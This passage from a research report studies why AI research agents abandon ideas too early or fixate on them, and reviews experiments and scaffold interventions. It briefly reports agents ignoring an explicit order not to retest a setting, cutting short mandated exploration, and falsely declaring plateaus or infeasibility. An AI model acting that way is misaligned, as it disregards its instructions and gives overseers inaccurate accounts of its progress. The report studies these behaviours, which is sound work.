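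Cai and colleagues' runs each used between $60 and $1,000 in model credit. Suppose a run costs $100, contains five switches, and yields three usable forks, and each copy gets $20. Then 42 runs cost $4,200 and the 252 copies cost $5,040. Forks from the same run resemble one another, and if their results correlate at 0.2, the test needs 40 per cent more runs and copies, which brings the total to about $13,000, excluding GPU time. With $3,000 runs like those of Kirgis and colleagues, the same plan would cost close to $400,000, so the first tests should use short tasks that a program can score.

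With a fixed number of copies, it is probably better to fork a run at more points than to make more copies at each point. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which forks coding runs to produce training signals, found that spreading forks over more decision points worked at least as well as making more copies at each, although it trained each version only once.

The tools for restarting an agent from a saved state already exist. *Returning to Development States* (2026) saves a coding agent's entire sandbox during a run and starts new attempts from it. *SecondChance* (2026) checks every restored copy against recorded tool outputs, stored values and file fingerprints before letting the agent act. Without such checks, an attempt could fail because its copy is missing a file, and the failure could be mistaken for evidence that the idea was bad.

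### Planting ideas of known value

Researchers could avoid estimating an idea's value by supplying ideas whose value they already know. They would give the agent a research problem and several suggestions, half of them good and half dead ends. Both kinds would give a disappointing first result, but the logs would contain a clue that distinguishes them, such as a training curve that is still falling. The researchers would then count how often the agent develops each kind further. These invented results show what the three explanations predict.

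| Explanation | Good ideas developed, out of 10 | Dead ends developed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature switching | 2 | 1 |
| Fixation | 9 | 8 |
| Sound judgement | 9 | 2 |

A variant of the test would use a good idea with a bug planted in its code. An agent that finds the bug and continues with the idea can tell a bad idea from a bad implementation.

Nobody appears to have run the whole design, but parts of it exist. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gives agents the tuning logs of an unproductive direction and tests whether they recommend stopping. An agent that always recommends stopping would get full marks on that task alone, so the design must also include good ideas. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has a published paper's author supply a follow-up direction, so that a weak result doesn't reflect a poor choice of idea. But nobody has pursued those directions yet, so their value is unknown.

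*Failing to Explore* (2026) uses tasks whose best possible answer is known exactly. In one task, models query a mathematical function with several hidden peaks. They often committed early to a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it, which fits this report's definition of fixation. Simple search programs beat them at every query budget. However, the detailed analysis covers a small 2024 model, and querying a function is much easier than developing an idea.

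If a model develops 80 per cent of good ideas and 50 per cent of dead ends, detecting the difference takes about 40 trials of each kind, or $8,000 per model at $100 a run. Finding out which ideas are good costs much more. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used unpublished ideas that expert researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours each implementing. At that rate, twenty ideas would take one person about a year of full-time work. Published ideas cost less, but their results may be in the model's training data.

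### Crossing models with scaffolds

A preference that belongs to the model should persist when the model runs in a different scaffold. Researchers can test this by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Many existing comparisons can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found 93 models that appear in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds that appear with only one model.

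Where the results overlap, the model accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 per cent and the particular pairing of the two for 5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models with each of two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

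These figures may seem to conflict with the large scaffold effects that Zou and colleagues found with a single model because Ríos-García and colleagues used two simple loops of acting and observing, which differ much less from each other than hill-climbing and tree search do. Their percentages also describe success, and a scaffold can change how an agent searches without changing how often it succeeds.

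The only large study of breadth that crosses models with scaffolds, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examines ideas before any experiment is run. It reports results separately for five models and five scaffolds, one of which is a single prompt. AI ideas scored lower than human papers on breadth, by 0.027 to 0.067 depending on the model and 0.029 to 0.058 depending on the scaffold. They were also closer to the starting papers than human papers were, by 0.072 to 0.121 across models and 0.027 to 0.144 across scaffolds. The choice of scaffold therefore affected distance from the starting papers more than the choice of model did, while the model had slightly more effect on breadth.

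For switching, the crossed design is still a proposal. It would work best with forced-continuation forks in every combination of model and scaffold, because a model can have the same switching habit in every scaffold and that habit can still be sensible. If a model prefers to switch too early, the gain from forced continuation, $\Delta$, should be positive in every scaffold. If it fixates, the gain from forced leaving should be positive in every scaffold. If its judgement is sound, neither gain should be positive in any scaffold. If the sign changes between scaffolds but is the same for all models within each one, the cause is the scaffold.

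Small versions of this test will give misleading results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks each. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 27 percentage points, but even that difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.29$). A plausible design has four models, three scaffolds, twelve tasks and three repeats, or 432 runs. At $100 a run, with three forks in each and $20 for each copy, the model use would cost about $95,000. Zou and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours each, so the main runs alone would need about 13,000 hours of machine time. Researchers should also register their hypotheses before collecting data, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) did for three scaffolds and five models, because they could otherwise easily find a pattern afterwards by redrawing the boundaries between ideas.

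### Changing the announced budget

An agent may leave ideas quickly because it expects to run out of time. Researchers can test this by giving the agent different budgets and comparing the same early stretch of each run. Because a larger budget doesn't always justify longer work on each idea, the test should include a planted idea that gives good results, but only after ten experiments.

A sound agent would skip that idea with a budget of eight experiments and see it through with a budget of 100. An agent that drops the idea early under both budgets switches prematurely when it has 100 experiments. An agent that pursues it under both is insensitive to the budget, and if it also keeps working on planted dead ends, it is fixated. If 100 experiments cost $100, forty runs at each budget would cost about $4,300 per model.

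Nobody appears to have run this test on research ideas, but a related experiment on web search suggests that telling agents their budget matters. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their budget searched broadly when it was large and made a few targeted queries when it was small, while agents that couldn't see it searched the same way in both cases. The evidence for this change of strategy comes from case studies. Cai and colleagues never told their agents the budget, so those agents had no basis for deciding how long they could spend on an idea.

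Displaying the budget doesn't guarantee that the agent can use that information. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, as they worked, how much more budget they would need. Stronger agents tended to predict better, but the correlation was weak (about 0.35). An agent might drop an idea only because it misjudged how long the idea would take, so researchers should also ask for these predictions during the test. *RSIGym* (2026) already provides a suitable environment, where each call reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else fixed.

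### Giving experts the same decisions

The Kaggle comparisons gave people weeks and agents hours. A fairer test would give experts the same task, tools, computing power and deadline as the agents. Zhang and colleagues did this for slot-machine games, but no study seems to have done it for switching between research ideas. If experts stay with ideas longer and get better results, that would be evidence that the agents switch too early, and if experts leave ideas sooner and do better, that would be evidence that the agents fixate. If the agents do as well as the experts, their habits are at least no worse for this kind of task. Hiring twenty experts for 40 hours each would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour, and twenty people would still be a small sample.

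Researchers can't copy a person at the moment of decision, but they can give a person the agent's saved files. A further proposal is to show three experts each fork from the forced-continuation test, without telling them what the agent did next, and ask whether they would stay or leave. If each expert spent half an hour per decision, 126 forks would take 189 hours and cost about $19,000. Suppose the agent left, but the copies forced to stay gained more. If the experts would have stayed, the agent overlooked something that people could see at the time. If the experts would also have left, the switch was a mistake only in hindsight.

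## What could cause shallow search?

An agent that drops an idea after two weak results may judge ideas poorly, or it may have mistaken a bug for evidence against the idea. These two causes would leave similar logs but need different fixes. The table lists six possible causes. More than one could affect the same run, and most could make the agent either switch ideas too early or stay with one too long, depending on which way it errs.

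| Candidate cause | How it leads to premature switching | How it leads to fixation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of ideas | A good idea looks weak | A weak idea looks good | Measured on written proposals, not on ideas already under test |
| Confusing a bad idea with a bad implementation | The agent blames the idea for a bug | The agent adjusts settings when the idea is at fault | Clear cases in logs and one small experiment |
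| Long records of past attempts | A hasty verdict stays in the record | Old attempts pull new ones towards them | Good for repetition, conjecture for early switching |
| Training on short tasks graded by outcome | Quick results earn most of the reward | Small, safe changes pay off soonest | Shown in one small model, conjecture for leading models |
| Misjudging time | The agent expects follow-up work to take too long | The agent expects success soon | Timing errors well measured, their effect on switching conjecture |
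| Cheap proposals and costly diagnosis | A new idea takes seconds, a diagnosis hours | New ideas repeat a familiar template | Good for the template, conjecture for the cost |

### Poor judgement of ideas

An agent that can't tell which ideas deserve more work will divide its effort badly. *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer, and researchers from outside the discussion agreed with it 77 per cent of the time.

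Models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Fable 5 scored 60 only at maximum reasoning effort, and 48 at low effort. On 92 independent pairs, guessing would give a score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so even the best result is at the edge of the range expected from chance.

The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A research agent with the same bias might favour ideas that match its task description over ideas that its own results support.

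The human standard is less reliable than the 77 per cent figure suggests. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, so many pairs of proposals have no agreed answer to judge a model against. Experts can also misjudge which ideas will succeed. The researchers who ran Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents had expected failure from many of the directions that worked.

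Baig and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, TastyBench, which uses citations instead of preferences. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning for language models, by how fast they gained citations. A model produces its own ranking by reading short descriptions of the papers' core ideas and repeatedly picking the better of two. The score is the correlation between the two rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when instructed to pick the idea that would gain citations faster. Gemini reached 0.525 after reading whole introductions and methods sections, but those often hint at how well the method worked. The models date from 2025, and citations depend on fashion as well as merit.

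Both benchmarks test judgement before any experiment is run, whereas an agent deciding whether to continue has results to look at. Poor judgement alone would lead agents to keep bad ideas as well as abandon good ones. It can explain why they would abandon good ideas more often than they keep bad ones only if it is biased towards abandoning ideas.

*Agon* describes such a lean. In its system, reviewing agents marked down risky proposals with large possible benefits, and the agents revising the proposals accepted every criticism without checking it. One reviewer claimed a conflict with an earlier paper after reading only its abstract. The conflict didn't exist, but the revising agent changed the idea anyway. After several rounds, the idea had become a safe and uninteresting benchmark. The six-day runs became less ambitious in a similar way, but the *Agon* cases come from ordinary use, not a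 controlled test.

### Blaming the idea for a broken experiment

Suppose three ideas in ten are good, bad ideas never work, and bugs or poor settings ruin the first experiment on three out of four good ideas. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good falls only from 30 to 24 per cent. An agent that trusts its code enough to expect nine in ten good ideas to work first time would put the chance at 4 per cent and move on. Its only mistake is underestimating how often a first experiment fails for reasons unrelated to the idea.

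*Agon* reports that its agents declared an idea infeasible after a single negative result. It attributes this to a lack of drive, but also notes that a model has never experienced a long series of failed first attempts, which would be enough to explain the behavior.

Their logs include an example of a wrong diagnosis. An inverted reward function made a tree search expand the worst option at every step. When asked about the poor results, the agent offered a plausible theory about the search formula and never looked at the reward values. Trehan and Chopra saw agents go on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95 per cent below its published level. The agents should have concluded from this gap that something was broken.

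It's harder to say how common this is. *Agon* classifies premature abandonment in one place as visible and correctable by a second agent, and in another as invisible and not currently fixable, so its examples are more useful than its categories.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a system built to improve how agents diagnose failed experiments. Most agents reflect once after a failure. The model reads the logs, settles on an explanation and acts on it. SAGE instead uses "multi-hypothesis failure attribution", in which one model call proposes three to five explanations and must cite evidence from the run for each. A second call, told to be sceptical, checks the evidence and scores how serious each problem is. A fixed rule then chooses the response to the most serious one.

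| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| The run produced no measurements | Repair the code |
| The experiment tests the wrong thing | Redesign the experiment |
| The method has a repairable flaw | Change the method and keep the hypothesis |
| The method has a fatal flaw | Drop the hypothesis |

The evidence includes the shape of the run's progress. If $g_{\text{first}}$ is the first improvement in the score and $g_{\text{last}}$ the latest, SAGE calculates

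$$D = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{last}}}{g_{\text{first}}}$$

If the score's first gain was 4 points and its latest was 0.2, $D$ is 0.95, which suggests that progress has stalled. Scores that swing up and down suggest that the experiment is unstable rather than that the hypothesis is bad.

SAGE also has a safeguard against dropping hypotheses too readily. Before dropping one, it uses another model call to judge whether the experiment produced valid data. If the model is at least 60 per cent confident that it did, SAGE keeps the hypothesis and refines the method. Ma and colleagues want to keep small or negative effects that are worth reporting. But valid data are also what should count against a hypothesis, and the safeguard protects bad hypotheses as well as good ones, so SAGE could stay with a bad hypothesis too long instead of switching too early.

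SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, while the same system with ordinary reflection did so on 5. Two of the reflection version's failures were infrastructure faults. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the reflection version on 5 of 10, which is encouraging but could still be luck.

The result only weakly supports this cause. Many of the failed runs contained no real experiment (for example, a program file might contain only settings), and SAGE's gain comes from the whole procedure, including plain code repair. The comparison system also never dropped a hypothesis. After a failure, it only refined what it had, at most twice, so the experiment is better evidence about agents that persist with the wrong repair than about agents that abandon an idea too soon.

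### Long records of failed attempts

As a run goes on, the record of past attempts takes up more of what the model reads before it makes its next choice. The clearest danger is repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small language models and found that leaving a failed action word for word in the context makes the model more likely to repeat it. This effect predicts fixation and makes later attempts in the same run worth less than fresh ones.

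Forgetting could also cause repetition, but it doesn't explain every case. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions included a warning that this causes overfitting and an order not to test it again. Each time, the agent reasoned that the context had changed. Since it already had the warning in its instructions, it isn't clear that a better memory would have helped.

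A tree search can be shallow because its branches don't share their records. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), the tree is "wide only on paper" when agents have no common memory, because they keep producing nearly identical programs.

The agent's log might also cause it to switch ideas too early. *Camyla* (2026), which describes a research system for medical imaging, warns that a syntax error can sit in the log beside a conclusion that a whole research direction won't work. An agent that confuses the two could abandon an idea because of a syntax error. The paper gives this as the reason for the system's layered memory but doesn't measure the effect.

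If long records were themselves harmful, agents should do better with less history. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of managing the record in otherwise identical agents, all with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. The agents made 100 attempts at each of 10 Kaggle competitions and 50 at each of 50 problems that involved writing fast code for graphics processors. The baseline deleted the oldest attempts when space ran out. A second version merged old attempts into a running summary. A third, called folding, kept a short digest of every attempt and let the agent reopen any attempt in full.

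Folding scored highest for all three models on both benchmarks, with an average gain of 8.6 per cent over the baseline. The running summary gained 0.3 per cent. So agents did better with more of their history, as long as they could find individual attempts in it. Clutter still lowered scores, since deleting stored lessons that the agent hadn't used for five attempts raised them by an average of 4.1 per cent.

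These findings are compatible with the studies of repetition. With a digest, the agent learns what failed without seeing failed code that it could copy. Cai and colleagues' agents likewise did better when they lost their chat history but kept their files. The problem may therefore be verbatim records of failures, and is probably not context length alone.

### Training that favours quick results

Companies improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a high reward. If the tasks are short and only the final score counts, the model gets no training in spending hours on an idea that is slow to produce results.

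Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found a more specific bias. To save time, many copies of a model attempt tasks in parallel, and training uses each result as it arrives. If the model chooses program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, and $x$ takes time $\Delta t_x$ to run, the number of results from $x$ in a period $T$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

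Suppose a quick program takes one minute and scores 0.1 above average, while a slow one takes an hour and scores 1.0 above average. If the model chooses them equally often, training receives 60 quick results for every slow one. The total push towards the quick program is then $60 \times 0.1 = 6$, against 1 for the slow one, although the slow one scores much higher.

This happened on a text-classification task, where a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower solutions scored higher. Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by weighting each result by its running time, and the model stopped favouring fast solutions. In the example, this weighting changes 6 against 1 into 6 against 60.

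A second problem with grading only the outcome is that nearly finished work gets no credit. A program that fails while saving its answers gets no more reward than one that fails to load the data.

Some training methods keep the pressure for speed. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) trains agents to earn the most reward per unit of time, penalizing each action for the time it takes. A long experiment is then worthwhile only if it earns more than the agent could have earned elsewhere in the same time. This rule makes sense when time is scarce, but an agent trained this way may learn to run short experiments by default and keep doing so even when it has days to spare.

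The idea that training causes shallow search in the leading models is still conjecture. Qwen2.5-3B wrote only one program per attempt, so it had no earlier idea to return to. Companies also reveal little about the tasks they train on. In Fei and colleagues' runs, models in the same scaffold differed widely in how often they quit early. If training is responsible, the details of each company's training must matter a great deal.

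### Misjudging time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that language models process tokens and have no internal clock. An agent that expects a follow-up experiment to take too long has a reason to skip it.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to forecast how long 222 tasks would take them, then timed them. Most forecasts were too high, including 83 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were typically about three times the actual time. If such an agent had 12 hours left and a promising idea that needed six more hours of work, it would expect the work to take 18 hours and drop the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also overestimated, but typically by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4.

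Agents in the same study were told how long to work. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, and Fable 5.1 in only 4 per cent. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early in 89 per cent of runs, typically after about a third of the requested time. The difference persisted when the researchers swapped the two models' scaffolds, so it comes mostly from the models.

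The unspent budgets in the six-day runs may not be connected to this, because stopping early was often reasonable. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the longest time request produced the same score as the shortest, though it was typically 16 times longer. Astra sometimes finished and then slept until its time was up. On open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve, a request 16 times longer made Fable work roughly eight times longer, compared with less than twice as long across the whole set.

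Agents also don't generally lose track of the time they have already spent. When Sol could see the session's timestamps, its estimates of its past running time were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed such cues, the factor rose to 5.38. The Opus agents in the six-day runs could check their remaining time and money at any point, so losing track of time is a poor explanation for their early decisions. It is more plausible that they misjudged what an idea still needed, but nobody has compared agents' forecasts with when they switched ideas.

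### Cheap proposals and costly diagnosis

A model can write a new research idea in seconds, while finding out why the last one failed may take a day and still leave the answer unclear. An agent that considers how quickly it can write a new idea, but not how long the idea will take to test, will keep proposing new ones.

The new ideas may also resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that language models produce ideas at almost no extra cost but with less variety than people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, against 12 per cent of the human ideas.

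The main operations also differed. In the two models that the study examined more closely, 34 per cent of ideas mainly proposed to "integrate" things, compared with 2 per cent of human ideas. People proposed to "replace" something in 9 per cent of their ideas, and the models did so in 1 per cent. Researchers usually need to know what is wrong with a component before they propose replacing it, but they can propose combining two methods after reading only two abstracts. The models' preference for integrating is therefore consistent with skipping the diagnosis, though they had no experiments to diagnose in this study.

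The training text may encourage that preference. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observe that the literature rarely records why an obvious strategy fails. Models are therefore trained on many finished proposals but few accounts of failed attempts. Human researchers read the same literature, but they also remember their own failures.

If this is the cause, runs should be both narrow and shallow, with the same underlying idea reappearing under many new titles. The claim about effort is still conjecture. It could be tested directly by varying how much effort a new proposal or a diagnosis takes and checking whether agents change what they do.

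### Does more thinking widen the search?

If models fall back on familiar ideas because they think too little, longer reasoning should produce more varied ones. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity* tested this with more than 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model generated ideas from the same scientific keywords at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the average distance between the embeddings of ideas for the same keyword grew by 13 to 36 per cent, while judge models' ratings of originality, feasibility and clarity did not change.

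More thinking therefore widened the range of proposals, but a model at low effort did at least as well as one at high effort on the groups of keywords tested when it was given Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers along with their probabilities. This used 80 to 100 per cent fewer reasoning tokens per idea than high effort.

The comparison with published papers found the opposite. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of its ideas that started from connecting separate work rose from 50 to 71 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 52 to 59 per cent. Both models' ideas became less like the human ones and fell into fewer categories.

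The two results can both be right. Embeddings reflect differences in topic and wording, so two proposals to combine different pairs of methods may lie far apart, while a classification by type of idea puts them together. The studies also used different models, and one started from a keyword while the other started from a set of related papers. The classification is probably more relevant to an agent's breadth, because an idea here means a mechanism and not a topic. But it covers only two models, neither among the strongest.

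What an agent reads may matter more than how much it thinks. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared ideas that models wrote with and without papers to read. With reasoning switched on, ideas from the same set of papers were 17 to 25 per cent less varied than ideas written without papers, for all five ways of choosing the papers. Using different sets of papers added variety that repeated attempts with the same set did not. An agent that rereads the same few papers before every proposal may therefore keep returning to similar ideas, however long it thinks.

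## Which instructions and environments keep agents on an idea?

Researchers can change how long an agent stays with an idea without retraining the model, by rewriting its instructions or the scaffold around it. Committing agents to a research direction for a fixed period has improved results, and so has periodically erasing their memory of what they have tried. The second approach conflicts with the first less than it seems to, because it keeps the best work and mainly erases the conversation that produced it.

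Written instructions are the easiest thing to change, but agents don't always follow them. In the six-day runs, the agents cut short the 48 hours of exploration that their instructions called for. Adding rules may not help, since *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement in research agents, warns that models find instructions harder to follow as the set grows. When Tam and colleagues turned an agent's proven lessons into permanent rules, scores rose by an average of 3.0 per cent, slightly less than when the scaffold deleted unused lessons. Other researchers have therefore built persistence into the agent's environment.

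### Sixty ticks on one direction

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own questions, run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and write to one another. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent reads an update and gives one response. The tasks have no score, so the agents must judge for themselves whether a result matters. Du and Chung expected a "streetlight effect", in which agents drift towards questions that are easy to answer, and added two mechanisms to counter it.

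The first is a Supervisor, an agent that may not run experiments, publish or suggest research directions. After 20 ticks in Station, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal that explains why a human researcher would care about the direction and promises to pursue it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor approves almost any complete proposal and then checks on the agent about every ten ticks. If the agent reports bad results and asks to leave early, the Supervisor is instructed to refuse and tell it to dig deeper, debug or try another implementation. The only exception is work that is impossible, for instance because an essential software package is missing. After 60 ticks, the agent may extend its project or propose a new one.

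The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own record as if it were an outside human expert. Station draws the questions at random from eleven prompts. For the prompt on "pivot speed", the agent judges whether it is "hopping between research directions recklessly" or is stuck in one class of methods, and then writes a policy for when to change direction. Other prompts cover long-term planning, overclaiming, and tasks that take effort but produce no progress. GPT-5.5 writes all the reviews, even for agents that otherwise run on Claude or Gemini.

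To test the system, Du and Chung took three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents received each paper's question and experimental materials but not its findings, and they had no web access. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. They then measured the percentage of those parts that the final report stated and supported with evidence. Two other systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and The AI Scientist-v2, worked on the same questions.

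| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing network plans | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Simple structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| How recurrent networks represent time | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0–11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4–20.6 |

These scores partly measure depth, because some findings depend on others. In the planning task, an agent must locate the network's plans in its internal activity before it can change one and check whether the network behaves differently. Station recovered 99.1 per cent of the findings about where plans are and 60.5 per cent of those about changing them. The AI Scientist-v2 running Claude recovered 52.8 per cent of the first kind and none of the second. Station also had trouble with the deepest findings in the language-model task, where it recovered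 all the basic structure but only 18.5 per cent of the findings about how to use that structure for prediction.

### How much did commitment contribute?

The gap between Station and the other systems doesn't measure the effect of commitment, because Station differs from them in many other ways. It mixes three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents and one GPT-5.5 agent, while each baseline run used a single model family. Its agents can also read and build on one another's papers.

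Du and Chung matched the hours spent on experiments rather than the token budgets, so those differed too. Station wrote 5.8 to 11.0 million tokens per run and Codex wrote 1.8 to 4.3 million. This difference probably explains little of the gap. After 100 ticks, Station had written at most 4.0 million tokens and had already recovered an average of 61.2 per cent of the findings. The AI Scientist-v2 usually wrote more tokens than Station did in a full run.

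The best evidence about commitment comes from running the planning task without the Supervisor or Meta Reflection. Recovery fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, mostly because agents recovered fewer of the findings about changing plans. The two mechanisms therefore account for about a third of Station's lead over the best baseline on this task (17.9 of 56.6 points). Because the researchers removed both at once, we can't tell which one helped. Each version had only three runs, and nobody has repeated the comparison on the other two tasks.

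The agents changed direction somewhat less often with the mechanisms in place. An average project lasted 67.0 ticks with them and 55.5 without. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the Supervisor requires 60 ticks. It is more surprising that agents free to leave at any time still stayed with a direction for nearly that long. Their projects lacked depth more than time, since, according to Du and Chung, these agents kept looking for new concepts inside the network and often failed to connect them to the main question.

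The researchers also report that agents followed 71.7 per cent of 92 reflections with experiments that deepened or checked their current work. They don't say how often agents do this without reflecting, so we can't tell whether reflection was the cause. If Station draws its prompts with equal probability, only about eight of the 92 reflections would have come from a prompt about pivot speed. In the example that Du and Chung describe, reflection helped the agent choose a better target. The agent had been studying how the network keeps track of walls, which never move. After reflecting, it applied the same analysis to the boxes that the network has to push, which brought it back to the question of planning.

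Longer runs added little, with average recovery rising by only 1.5 points between ticks 100 and 300. An agent can complete at most one 60-tick commitment in the first 100 ticks, so most of what the agents found came during or before their first full commitment.

Chung also coauthored the planning paper, so the researchers knew one of the answers unusually well when they prepared the task, but they fixed the list of findings in advance. One of the planning paper's authors, who didn't know which system had written each report, agreed with the automated grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

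On a task with no paper to rediscover, Station's agents produced a chain of results. They studied how one language model can pass a preference for cats to another through training data that contains only numbers. They found that the preference transferred best when the set of trainable add-on weights was medium-sized. They then investigated why, and used what they learned to restore the effect in a case where it had failed, by training only the network's early layers. Du and Chung tested this fix on four other animals, and it worked for them too. But a researcher outside the project later found that the original pattern disappears with better learning rates and enough data. A little tuning at the start would have shown the agents that their first result was less general than it looked.

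### Copying the files and clearing the chat

Fork-and-flush, which Cai and colleagues tested on 13 tasks, addresses the opposite problem. They found that a long run tends to stay within one family of approaches, which they call an "idea basin". They suspect that the agent's own conversation keeps leading it back to it.

The method starts with four separate agents and keeps the one with the highest score as the leader. The leader works alone until the run has used 33 per cent of its budget. The scaffold then makes four copies of the leader's files, gives each copy to an agent with an empty chat, and lets each agent use about 6 per cent of the budget. The best of the four becomes the new leader, and the scaffold repeats this at 66 per cent. If the opening round also gives each agent 6 per cent, the surviving line of work receives about 46 per cent of the budget and the discarded branches receive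 the rest.

With equal budgets, fork-and-flush scored 66.0 per cent higher on average than a single long run and 44.4 per cent higher than the best of four short runs. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The percentages overstate the typical gain because they come from rescaled scores, which give small differences the same weight as large ones. The average score rose from 23.7 to 57.5 on one contest problem, but only from 72.59 to 72.81 on a network-layout problem.

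On 11 of the tasks, copying alone raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.57, slightly more than clearing the chat alone did. Doing both raised it to 0.71.

In one run, the agents had to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. Three of the four fresh agents went on refining the leader's approach, but the fourth started with a very different program. On the researchers' map of approaches, this program was 43 times as far from the previous one as a typical step (10 times on a second map). The agent then spent a long time making small improvements to the new approach and finished with a score of 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median single run.

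One option is to intervene when progress plateaus, as AdaptiveSearch, the agent built by Zou and colleagues, does. Cai and colleagues first tried a plateau trigger too, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before it fired. Tiny gains kept resetting the trigger's timer, so an agent could keep making small improvements within one approach without counting as stuck. A fixed schedule avoids this problem.

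### Restarting from the best solution

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) erase much more. Their scaffold periodically deletes the agents' conversations and all earlier attempts, keeping only the best solution and its score. They tested it on teams of four DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents that could read one another's solutions, with three deletions per run. On four tasks, with three runs each, the teams beat a single agent by up to 39 per cent and four separate agents by up to 15 per cent at the same cost.

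Those comparisons combine the effects of forgetting and of sharing solutions. Tan and colleagues separated the two effects by copying stalled runs. One copy kept its memory and the other lost it, and each then made 30 more proposals. The table shows how much the best score rose.

| Agents | Continue | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

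The copies that forgot also cost about half to two thirds as much to run, since the agents had less text to reread. As in the forced-continuation test, both copies start from the same state, but here they differ in what they remember, not in which idea they must pursue. The experiment covers one task with three repeats, and the team's gains varied widely.

Judging by the logs, memory may have held the agents back by leading them to conclude too early that they could make no more progress. On a task to make a program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated chip, single agents ended 532 of their 763 turns without proposing anything, and in 531 of those they declared that they had reached a plateau. One agent wrote that 1,710 cycles was the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and a team that forgot reached 1,077.

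In another session, an agent rejected a new design because it had misjudged the resources it would need. It later corrected the mistake but still didn't build the design because it now considered it too complex and risky. The agent ran no experiments for eleven turns in a row. Nobody knows whether the design would have worked, because the agent never tested it.

Over their first ten proposals on the contest problem, agents that forgot changed a median of 40 lines at a time, compared with 6 for agents that continued. They also wrote about three times as much reasoning.

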